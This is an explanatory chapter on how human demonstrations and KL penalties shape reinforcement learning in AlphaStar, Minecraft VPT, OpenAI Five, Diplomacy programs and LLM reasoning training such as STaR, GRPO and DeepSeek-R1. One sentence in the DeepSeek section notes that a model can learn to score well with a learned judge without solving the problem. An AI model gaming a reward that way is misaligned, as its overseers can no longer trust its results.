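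## StarCraft, Minecraft and Diplomacy, where the human start mattered more

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go ends with a winner, even when both players move at random. But many tasks give no reward until a program completes a long and exact sequence of steps, which almost never happens by chance. In Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things, chopping one log from a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions with the normal controls. A policy that randomly attacks half the time would do this about once in 10^18 attempts.

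Go is also a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that does not lose on average whatever the opponent does, so a program can look for it by playing only itself. That guarantee disappears when a game has partners, or several rivals who can form alliances. Good play then depends on what the other players expect, and a program can't learn what people expect by playing copies of itself.

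### AlphaStar's imitation stage

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see everything the other is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities.

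New strategies are hard to find by trial and error in StarCraft because most of them get worse results at first. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often when it starts building aircraft, because it hasn't yet learned to use them. Reinforcement learning then discourages aircraft long before the policy could learn to win with them. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a program without prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies.

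The developers therefore began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the online rankings. They trained one policy for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings, and then trained each policy further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. For the Protoss race, this second step raised the policy's win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

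### Reward minus distance from human play

AlphaStar then learned from games against other versions of itself with a policy-gradient method, and it never used lookahead search. As with AlphaGo, the reward was the game's result. Throughout this stage, training also penalized the policy for moving away from the imitation policy. A common way to write such an objective is

average reward − λ · KL(π, τ), with KL(π, τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

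Here π is the policy in training and τ is the fixed imitation policy. The KL term is zero when the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely chose. The coefficient λ sets how much extra reward makes a departure from human play worthwhile. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at a very large λ, π stays nearly identical to τ.

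For a single decision, the best policy under this objective multiplies each τ(a) by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose people choose action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, but B earns 0.5 more on average. With λ = 1, the best policy plays B only 1.6% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it plays B 60% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it plays B practically always.

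The penalty discourages unusual actions but does not rule them out, unless the imitation policy gives them a probability of exactly zero. At λ = 0.1, an action that people choose 1% of the time needs an advantage of 0.46 to become as likely as the usual choice. An action they choose once in 10,000 times needs 0.92, only twice as much.

The formula also shows why the penalty protects skills that haven't yet led to any reward. When all the actions in a situation have the same expected reward, the best policy there is the imitation policy. Without the penalty, updates meant to improve one skill can change the network's behaviour everywhere else, with nothing to restore it.

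### A statistic for human strategies, and a league of opponents

AlphaStar's policy also receives a statistic, z, that summarizes a strategy from a human game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. During imitation, z identifies the strategy the human was following. During reinforcement learning, the developers drew z at random from human games and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following it, so the agents kept practicing strategies that were difficult to learn.

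The opponents came from what the researchers call a league. In StarCraft, ordinary self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. The main agents played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and most of the rest against past players, with more games against those that beat them most often. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents or in the whole league.

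After a main exploiter joined the league, the developers reset its weights to those of the imitation policy, which had been trained on human examples. It then began looking for a new weakness from that human-like start. The other exploiters had a 25% chance of the same reset. The league had 12 agents, each training on 32 TPUs for 44 days.

### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data by adding its uses one at a time in shorter training runs:

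| Use of human data | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same with the strategy statistic as well | 1,540 | 140 |

A program that never acts is rated 0 on this scale, and the game's "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without human data was still rated below 418 when the run ended.

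Ordinary reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy gained only 84 points over imitation alone, enough to win roughly 60% of games against it. The KL penalty and the strategy statistic added another 520, so 86% of the program's 604-point gain over imitation came from continuing to use human data during reinforcement learning. The human start was necessary in these runs, but most of its value was lost if training was free to move away from it.

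This split depends on the order the researchers added the parts, as with AlphaGo's components. They did not publish a run with the statistic but no penalty, so the statistic alone might have produced some of the 380 points credited to the penalty.

The runs also covered only one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and used no exploiters. Each stopped at 10^10 steps. One of AlphaStar's learners processed about 50,000 steps per second, so this amounts to a little over two days of training, compared with 44 days for the full program. A run without human data might have improved a great deal with more time.

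The choice of test opponents probably favoured the versions that used human data. Some had trained to follow particular human strategies, and the others came from the full league, whose members all started from the imitation policy. A program with no human data had never trained against anything like them. This can't explain a loss to the "Very Easy" opponent, but it may have widened the other gaps.

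In the same short setup, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,824. Ordinary self-play without past opponents reached 1,519, almost as high as the mixture of opponents in the table, but its agents forgot more about how to beat earlier versions. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

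### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind tested three stages of AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. The imitation policy was rated above 84% of ranked players, with an average of 3,699 on a scale similar to Elo. After 44 days in the league, the finished agents were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. The interface limited how much of the map the agents could see at once and how fast they could act.

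These results don't show that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals. It ranked above 99.8% of the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, so up to 180 of them could have been stronger. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, had a higher rating, at 6,336. AlphaStar's opponents also didn't know whom they were playing and had no chance to study the program. Another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, said he could still spot weaknesses in its play.

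An earlier version had beaten both men 5–0 in December 2018, but under easier conditions. It played one race on one map, could see more of the map at once and had looser limits on its speed. Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. Komincz beat a prototype with a restricted view.

### Minecraft from online videos

The StarCraft researchers had complete records of what each player did. For most computer tasks, people have published only videos, which don't show which keys the person pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got around this in Minecraft. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the video frames before and after it. The researchers then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions,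 and trained an imitation policy on the result.

The imitation policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the people OpenAI had hired made 5.44. The policy proved more valuable as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Proficient players usually take more than 20 minutes. Making one requires a chain of items, from logs and planks through stone and iron tools to diamonds. The program got a reward for each item, so it didn't have to complete the whole chain before learning anything. Training ran for about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play.

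| Start of reinforcement learning | Total reward | How far the program got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | almost none | never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of all the videos | about 13 | mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Further imitation of videos about the early game | 25 | made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| The same, but without the KL penalty | stalled after 100,000 games | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

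The last row isolates the effect of the penalty, because the starting policy was the same as in the row above. Baker and colleagues attribute the stall to the program forgetting how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was learning to collect logs and make planks. It had learned to make the pickaxe from the videos but had not yet used the skill, and had lost it by the time it had the materials.

A human start helps only if the imitation policy sometimes takes the next useful step. The videos included players smelting iron, but the policy trained on all of them was so unlikely to do so that reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen. The same limit applies to language models, which can't learn in reinforcement learning from correct answers they never produce.

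The best version of the Minecraft program made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% of games and found diamonds in 15%. They made a diamond pickaxe in 12%, almost five times as often as the program.

### OpenAI Five began without human games

A long game doesn't always require human examples. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five by self-play, without an imitation stage. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend their bases, and a typical match takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for the program. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

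Human knowledge entered through the reward instead. At the start of the project, the developers drew up a list of results that players generally consider good and gave each a value:

- winning the game, 5 points
- destroying a defensive tower, 2.25 to 4.5 points
- dying, −1 point
- gaining gold, 0.006 points per unit

The reward had about 20 items. The opposing team's average reward was subtracted, so a team gained only by doing better than its opponents. Every reward except the one for winning was also multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because players collect much more late in the game. A tower worth 3 points at the start was worth about 0.65 after half an hour.

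Each player's reward was a mixture of its own and the team's average. Early in training, a larger individual share made it clearer which player's actions had earned the reward. The final aim was an equal split, so that players would act for the team.

The program followed simple rules written by the developers for buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and controlling the courier that delivers purchases. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters. The developers used human game records only to vary the items that characters bought during training.

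In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues based rewards only on wins and losses, with no intermediate rewards. The program learned much more slowly but still consistently beat a scripted opponent that could defeat beginners. Its rating was 155, on a scale where random play is rated 0, the scripted opponent about 100 and the version that beat Team OG 254.

The Minecraft program also had intermediate rewards but still made no progress from random weights. The difference is probably how soon random behaviour earns a reward. In Dota 2, health, gold and experience change all the time, and the program chose commands such as "attack this unit" instead of moving a mouse. In Minecraft, even the first item on the list required a long run of correct key presses. OpenAI Five also used a lot of computation to learn without human examples, training for 180 days on as many as 1,536 GPUs at once.

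### Diplomacy and incompatible conventions

In Dota 2, OpenAI Five controlled all five players on its team, so they could coordinate in any way that worked. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but each needs temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

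*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained by self-play from random weights. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. The number of possible orders is just as enormous with two players, so a program can learn to explore them without human data.

With seven players the results were very different. Each game had one copy of one program and six copies of another. If the programs were equally good, each copy would score 14.3% on average. SearchBot, an earlier program, combines an imitation policy with search. The "human-start program" began with networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play.

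| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than average among the human-like programs, and SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Weak play by one of them can't explain both results. When two DORA programs differed only in their random starting points, each also did badly among copies of the other.

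The researchers attribute this to seven-player Diplomacy having many stable but incompatible ways of playing. For example, two neighbours may both gain by attacking a third, but one has to move and the other has to support exactly that move. Either can take either role, as long as both expect the same thing. Self-play settles on some convention and then rewards every copy for keeping to it, much as drivers in a country all benefit from keeping to the same side of the road. Nothing in the training favours the convention people use, and more computation wouldn't help.

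A human start steers self-play towards conventions that work better with human-like players, as the score of 36.3% shows. The program with that score got its best results when an unchanging imitation policy suggested moves during training and training stopped early. It was still a poor model of people, as its most probable orders matched human ones only 37.8% of the time, compared with 29.1% for DORA (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*).

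### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues added the KL penalty to the search, in a method called piKL. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for every player from the imitation policy. It then looks for a set of policies in which each player's expected result, minus the penalty for departing from human play, is as high as possible given what the others do.

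With λ = 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. The small penalty helped because the other players in these games were imitation policies, so the program planned better when it predicted that they would act like people.

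In chess and Go, ordinary tree search already stays close to its priors, so taking those priors from a human-trained network can keep it close to human play. With 50 simulations per move, search raised a chess network's accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. For professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the program also won more than 90% of games against the same network without search. Strong players look ahead, so moderate search can make a program both stronger and better at predicting human moves. When the search relied too little on the human priors, accuracy fell below that of the network without search.

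### Diplodocus and Cicero

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalized search throughout self-play, with the imitation policy as a fixed anchor. Its program, Diplodocus, models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. It usually chooses its own moves with the lowest λ, so it can account for human behaviour in others without copying their mistakes.

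In games with mixed groups of opponents, DORA scored 13%, and a program that started from human networks but then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%. Keeping the human policy as the source of suggested moves during training raised this to 20%. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. As with AlphaStar, a human start alone added little compared with continued use of the human policy. Part of Diplodocus's lead came from its search during the games, but the unpenalized programs still did far worse when every program used the same search. The unpenalized programs also got worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

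The test with people consisted of 200 games and had 62 participants. Each game had one program and six humans, who didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | Average score in 50 games | Elo rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% (±4) | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% (±4) | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% (±4) | 6 |
| DORA | 13% (±3) | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the strength of the penalty during training. BRBot learned to play as well as possible against copies of the imitation policy. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans, as the researchers acknowledge. Its lead over DORA is much clearer, and that comparison is the relevant one for judging the value of human data. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus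 as the strongest, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns. Self-play from scratch would almost certainly not produce English, so a program that negotiates with people has to learn the language from them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers the other players' intentions from their messages and writes messages to further its own plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

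## Language models that learn from their own correct answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the model is a policy in the same sense as AlphaGo's network. The situation is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

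The imitation stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text that people wrote. To improve the resulting base model, developers have it write many answers to the same question and check each final answer. Writing many answers takes the place of search, and the check takes the place of the game's result. Developers then train the model on the answers that passed, much as expert iteration trains a network on the moves its search selected.

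Sampling answers is a crude kind of search. Unlike MCTS, it generates every answer to the end and doesn't use the results of one attempt to guide the next, but it needs no value function.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest version of the method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. They went through five steps:

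1. They trained a base model on the human-written solutions in the collection.
2. The trained model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.7, so unlikely tokens came up less often than the model's own probabilities would imply.
3. A program discarded every solution with a wrong final answer or an arithmetic mistake.
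4. From the rest, the program kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, because many solutions differed only in wording.
5. The researchers went back to the base model and trained it on the human solutions and the new ones together.

LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved 35.9% of the test problems when trained only on human solutions. Adding its own solutions to the training set raised this to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. The added solutions were different ways of solving questions already in the training set.

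The variety of the solutions mattered more than their number. The 7-billion-parameter model got about 53 of its 100 attempts per question right, and these used about five different lists of equations. A 33-billion-parameter model got almost 89 right, but these used fewer than three different lists, and training on them didn't improve the model at all. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the training questions. The stronger model was a worse source of new examples, much as AlphaGo's stronger policy was a worse guide for its search.

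### The target of the training

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Apart from the temperature setting and the removal of duplicates, the solutions that survive are samples from

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · r(x,y) / P(x), with P(x) = Σ p(y|x) · r(x,y)

P(x) is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The target q is therefore the model's distribution restricted to correct answers and scaled up so its probabilities sum to 1. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the same optimum for the model's reasoning.

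Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time: 3% with method A, 1% with method B and 1% with method C. The target gives these methods probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. A network that matched it exactly would solve the problem every time, but it would use A three times as often as B and would never use a method that the original model never used. Removing duplicates gives the rarer methods a larger share of the target if the sample contains all three methods, because each then supplies one training example.

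The network has to solve new problems, so it can't simply match the target for each training problem separately. Easy problems also supply far more examples than hard ones. With the same number of attempts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields 18 times as many correct solutions as one it solves 5% of the time. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) therefore used at most ten solutions per problem.

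### What 64 samples can find

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 64 attempts, the results depend heavily on p:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one correct answer in 64 | Average number of correct answers in 64 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 32 | 5 |
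| 5% | 96% | 3.2 | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.64 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.064 | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. It depends on the model's coverage, which is the probability the model assigns to good solutions before this training starts. If a solution is ten times less likely, finding it takes about ten times as many attempts. The penalty was larger in AlphaGo's search, where a move with a tenth of the prior could take nearly a hundred times as long to be tried for the first time.

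A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, however many answers the developers sample. The model can get better at a problem it rarely solves if training on easier problems teaches it something that also helps with harder ones. If its chance of success on each attempt rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 47%.

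### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had built an earlier form of this loop in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"). They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten questions with worked reasoning and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands more. They trained the original model on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%. When trained to answer without reasoning, GPT-J reached 60.0% and a model 30 times larger reached 73.0%.

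STaR made only one attempt at each question in this way, so it soon ran out of new questions it could solve. When the model got a question wrong, STaR therefore put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. It then trained the model on this reasoning as if there had been no hint. Without the hints, the CommonsenseQA score was 68.8%.

An experiment on adding whole numbers shows how the loop moves from easy problems to hard ones. Without hints, the model generally did badly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. The model must also have some initial ability for the loop to work. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

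*Beyond Human Data* returned to sampling many answers, using a method called ReST-EM with larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. On a set of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem in each of three rounds. The largest model reached 41.9% on the test problems. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so updating the model between rounds helped a little. But on programming problems, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model overfit a training set of only 2,342 problems.

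The researchers also compared training on human solutions with training on the model's own. They took about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once, then trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another copy on a model-written solution to each. The copy trained on model-written solutions did better. The researchers suggest that these solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write anyway.

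Human solutions could still be useful. The comparison left out about 2,500 problems, a third of the set, for which the model had found no correct answer and human solutions were the only examples available.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Checking the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. If a model makes two errors that cancel out, or guesses right, its solution passes and becomes a training example. These false positives are most common where guessing is easy. On a question with five choices, a model might reason correctly 5% of the time and otherwise pick at random. It would guess right in another 19% of attempts, so 79% of the solutions that passed would contain bad reasoning.

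False positives also make up a larger share of the accepted solutions to harder problems. Suppose the answer is a number, and faulty reasoning reaches it by chance in 0.5% of attempts. If the model solves a problem with sound reasoning in 5% of attempts, about 9% of the accepted solutions are false positives. That share rises to 83% if it does so in only 0.1% of attempts. More sampling finds more correct answers to the hardest problems, but faulty reasoning may have produced many of them.

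When Zelikman and colleagues tried raising the temperature as an alternative to hints, right answers with wrong reasoning became more common, and in the addition task the model's written steps gradually became meaningless. Singh and colleagues found that hints cause a similar problem, because a model given the answer can generate faulty reasoning that leads to it. Checking the arithmetic in each solution, as Yuan and colleagues did, catches some of the errors but misses correct calculations that answer the wrong question.

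### Rejection sampling in 2026

Researchers still use the method, with mixed results. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), it produced large gains that varied from run to run. Two runs that differed only in their random seed solved 60.1% and 55.7% of the easy and medium problems, and the best scores on hard problems were 42.9% and 37.0%. Differences of a few points between single runs, which are common in this literature, may therefore be due to chance.

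The same study also trained the model to produce more varied solutions. The resulting model's most likely answer was correct for only 39% of the hard problems, but at least one of its samples was correct for 82%. With a separate verifier to help choose among the samples, accuracy on hard problems rose from 53.4% to 56.5%. Of the model changes the study tested, this one gave the most consistent gains.

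*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) tested the method on reordering a list of items so that the correct one came first. With eight samples per question, the model produced a usable solution for 1,940 of 6,000 questions (32%), but training on these solutions never improved on the starting model. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. Eight random orderings of a ten-item list have a 57% chance of putting the correct item first at least once.

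*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that wrong attempts are thrown away. It examines a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's mistakes over repeated attempts and finds that harder problems lead to a wider range of errors. Its method, trajectory fusion, uses these attempts in training, so that the training data also includes examples of faulty reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

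In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model also learns from its wrong attempts. An automatic check provides the reward by comparing the answer with a known one, running tests on a computer program or verifying a proof. The training uses a policy-gradient method, as AlphaGo's self-play stage did, but the reward comes from this check instead of from games against an opponent.

A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score

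A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 3.87 and the others −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing, so this method also depends on coverage.

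The group average serves as the baseline, as v(s) did in AlphaGo's training. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually estimates the baseline with a separate value network, often about as large as the language model. This network has to predict the result of a half-written answer, which is hard because the language model may later correct what it has written.

Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training also reinforces any useless steps in a correct answer, just as AlphaGo's training reinforced blunders in the games the program won.

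#### How it differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RL with verifiable rewards raises the probability of correct answers, but it also lowers the probability of wrong ones. It samples new answers from the updated model throughout training, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning collects a large batch and then trains on it.

The first difference matters less than it seems because subtracting the average reward, like subtracting AlphaGo's baseline, doesn't change the average direction of the updates. For a single problem, the first step of both methods therefore points the same way on average.

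Continuous updating then makes RL differ from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model toward a fixed target, which in the earlier example keeps method A three times as likely as method B. In RL, the model samples A more often, so A's probability rises faster and its lead over B can keep growing. A and B earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't correct this imbalance.

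#### A direct comparison

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones, and retrained the original model on them. They started PPO from a model trained on human solutions.

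| Training | Problems solved by the model's most likely answer (7B / 13B) | At least one of 96 answers correct (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% / 48% | 72% / 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% / 53% | 80% / 88% |
| PPO, rewarded for correct answers | 44% / 51% | 77% / 85% |

Expert iteration did slightly better than PPO and needed about as many samples, though Havrilla and colleagues had expected PPO to need fewer. They conclude that neither method explored much beyond the solutions the model could already produce after supervised training. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) likewise finds that RL mostly selects among strategies that earlier training supplied. With 1,319 test questions, the two-point gap between the larger models in the comparison could be chance. All the models were small, and the problems were fairly easy. The comparison shows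 that expert iteration was competitive in 2024, but not that it would stay competitive in much longer training with larger models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For the first, R1-Zero, it skipped supervised training on worked solutions and began with reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model would explore.

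The researchers instructed R1-Zero to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They gave it one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but they didn't judge the reasoning itself. They avoided learned judges for these tasks because a model can learn to score well with a judge without solving the problem. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

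R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches, although it was never directly rewarded for any of this.

The training included a KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, whereas AlphaStar's reference policy stayed fixed. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the model changed without keeping it close to human text.

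#### Adding a supervised stage

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. Supervised training on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. Rejection sampling and another round of supervised training, on about 800,000 examples that included writing and other general tasks, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarizes it.
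4. More reinforcement learning, with learned judges of helpfulness and safety added for general questions.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | R1 after stage 2 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
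| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The supervised start made R1 much better at following instructions, and the finished model was also better at programming. The supervised start gave no clear advantage in mathematics or science, where R1-Zero scored higher on two of the three tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised start, because R1 also went through more training stages, and rewarding it for using one language slightly lowered its performance.

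Most of the reasoning in the examples for R1's first supervised stage came from R1-Zero, a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper, the researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. Because the reasoning came mostly from R1-Zero, a few thousand examples could bring R1 to 59.0% on AIME before it had any reinforcement learning of its own.

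#### What R1-Zero still learned from people

R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, while R1-Zero started from a base model trained to imitate human text. That model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. R1-Zero's final training used no human demonstrations of reasoning, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

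Some of those web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned reasoning from other AI systems. To test whether the method depends on this, the researchers applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. The method can therefore work without examples from earlier reasoning models, but it didn't work with every base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and they didn't improve meaningfully on AIME.

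#### Why tree search did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried MCTS, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The researchers had the language model break its answers into steps, searched over those steps guided by a value model, and trained both models on the results. They give two reasons why this didn't lead to steady improvement.

The first is the number of possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10^360 sequences of moves in Go. The researchers limited how far each point in the tree could be expanded, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good.

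The second is the value model, which guides every step of the search. AlphaGo's success depended on a value function that kept improving, but DeepSeek could not train an accurate enough value model for partial answers. The researchers say search did help when it used a value model trained beforehand, and that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into RL with verifiable rewards. It reports that exploring more systematically during training can often help more than training for longer.

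R1 does some of its searching within a single response, by trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. Later attempts can build on earlier ones, which separate samples can't do. On a set of mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens before answering, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

### AlphaProof, the closest heir of AlphaGo

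DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it had no reliable way to check them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that rests on bad reasoning won't pass, which rules out the false positives that come from checking only the final answer.

AlphaProof's training closely followed AlphaGo's sequence. Its network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from proofs that people had written in Lean, which taught it to predict the next step of a proof. It then improved through a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. The network suggested steps and estimated how much of the proof remained, while Lean computed what was left to prove after each step. The network was then trained on the proofs that the search found.

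Tree search is better suited to proofs in Lean than to reasoning in ordinary text. A step in Lean is a definite unit, like a move in Go, and Lean rejects invalid steps immediately, so the search doesn't have to judge whether an argument written in English is still valid.

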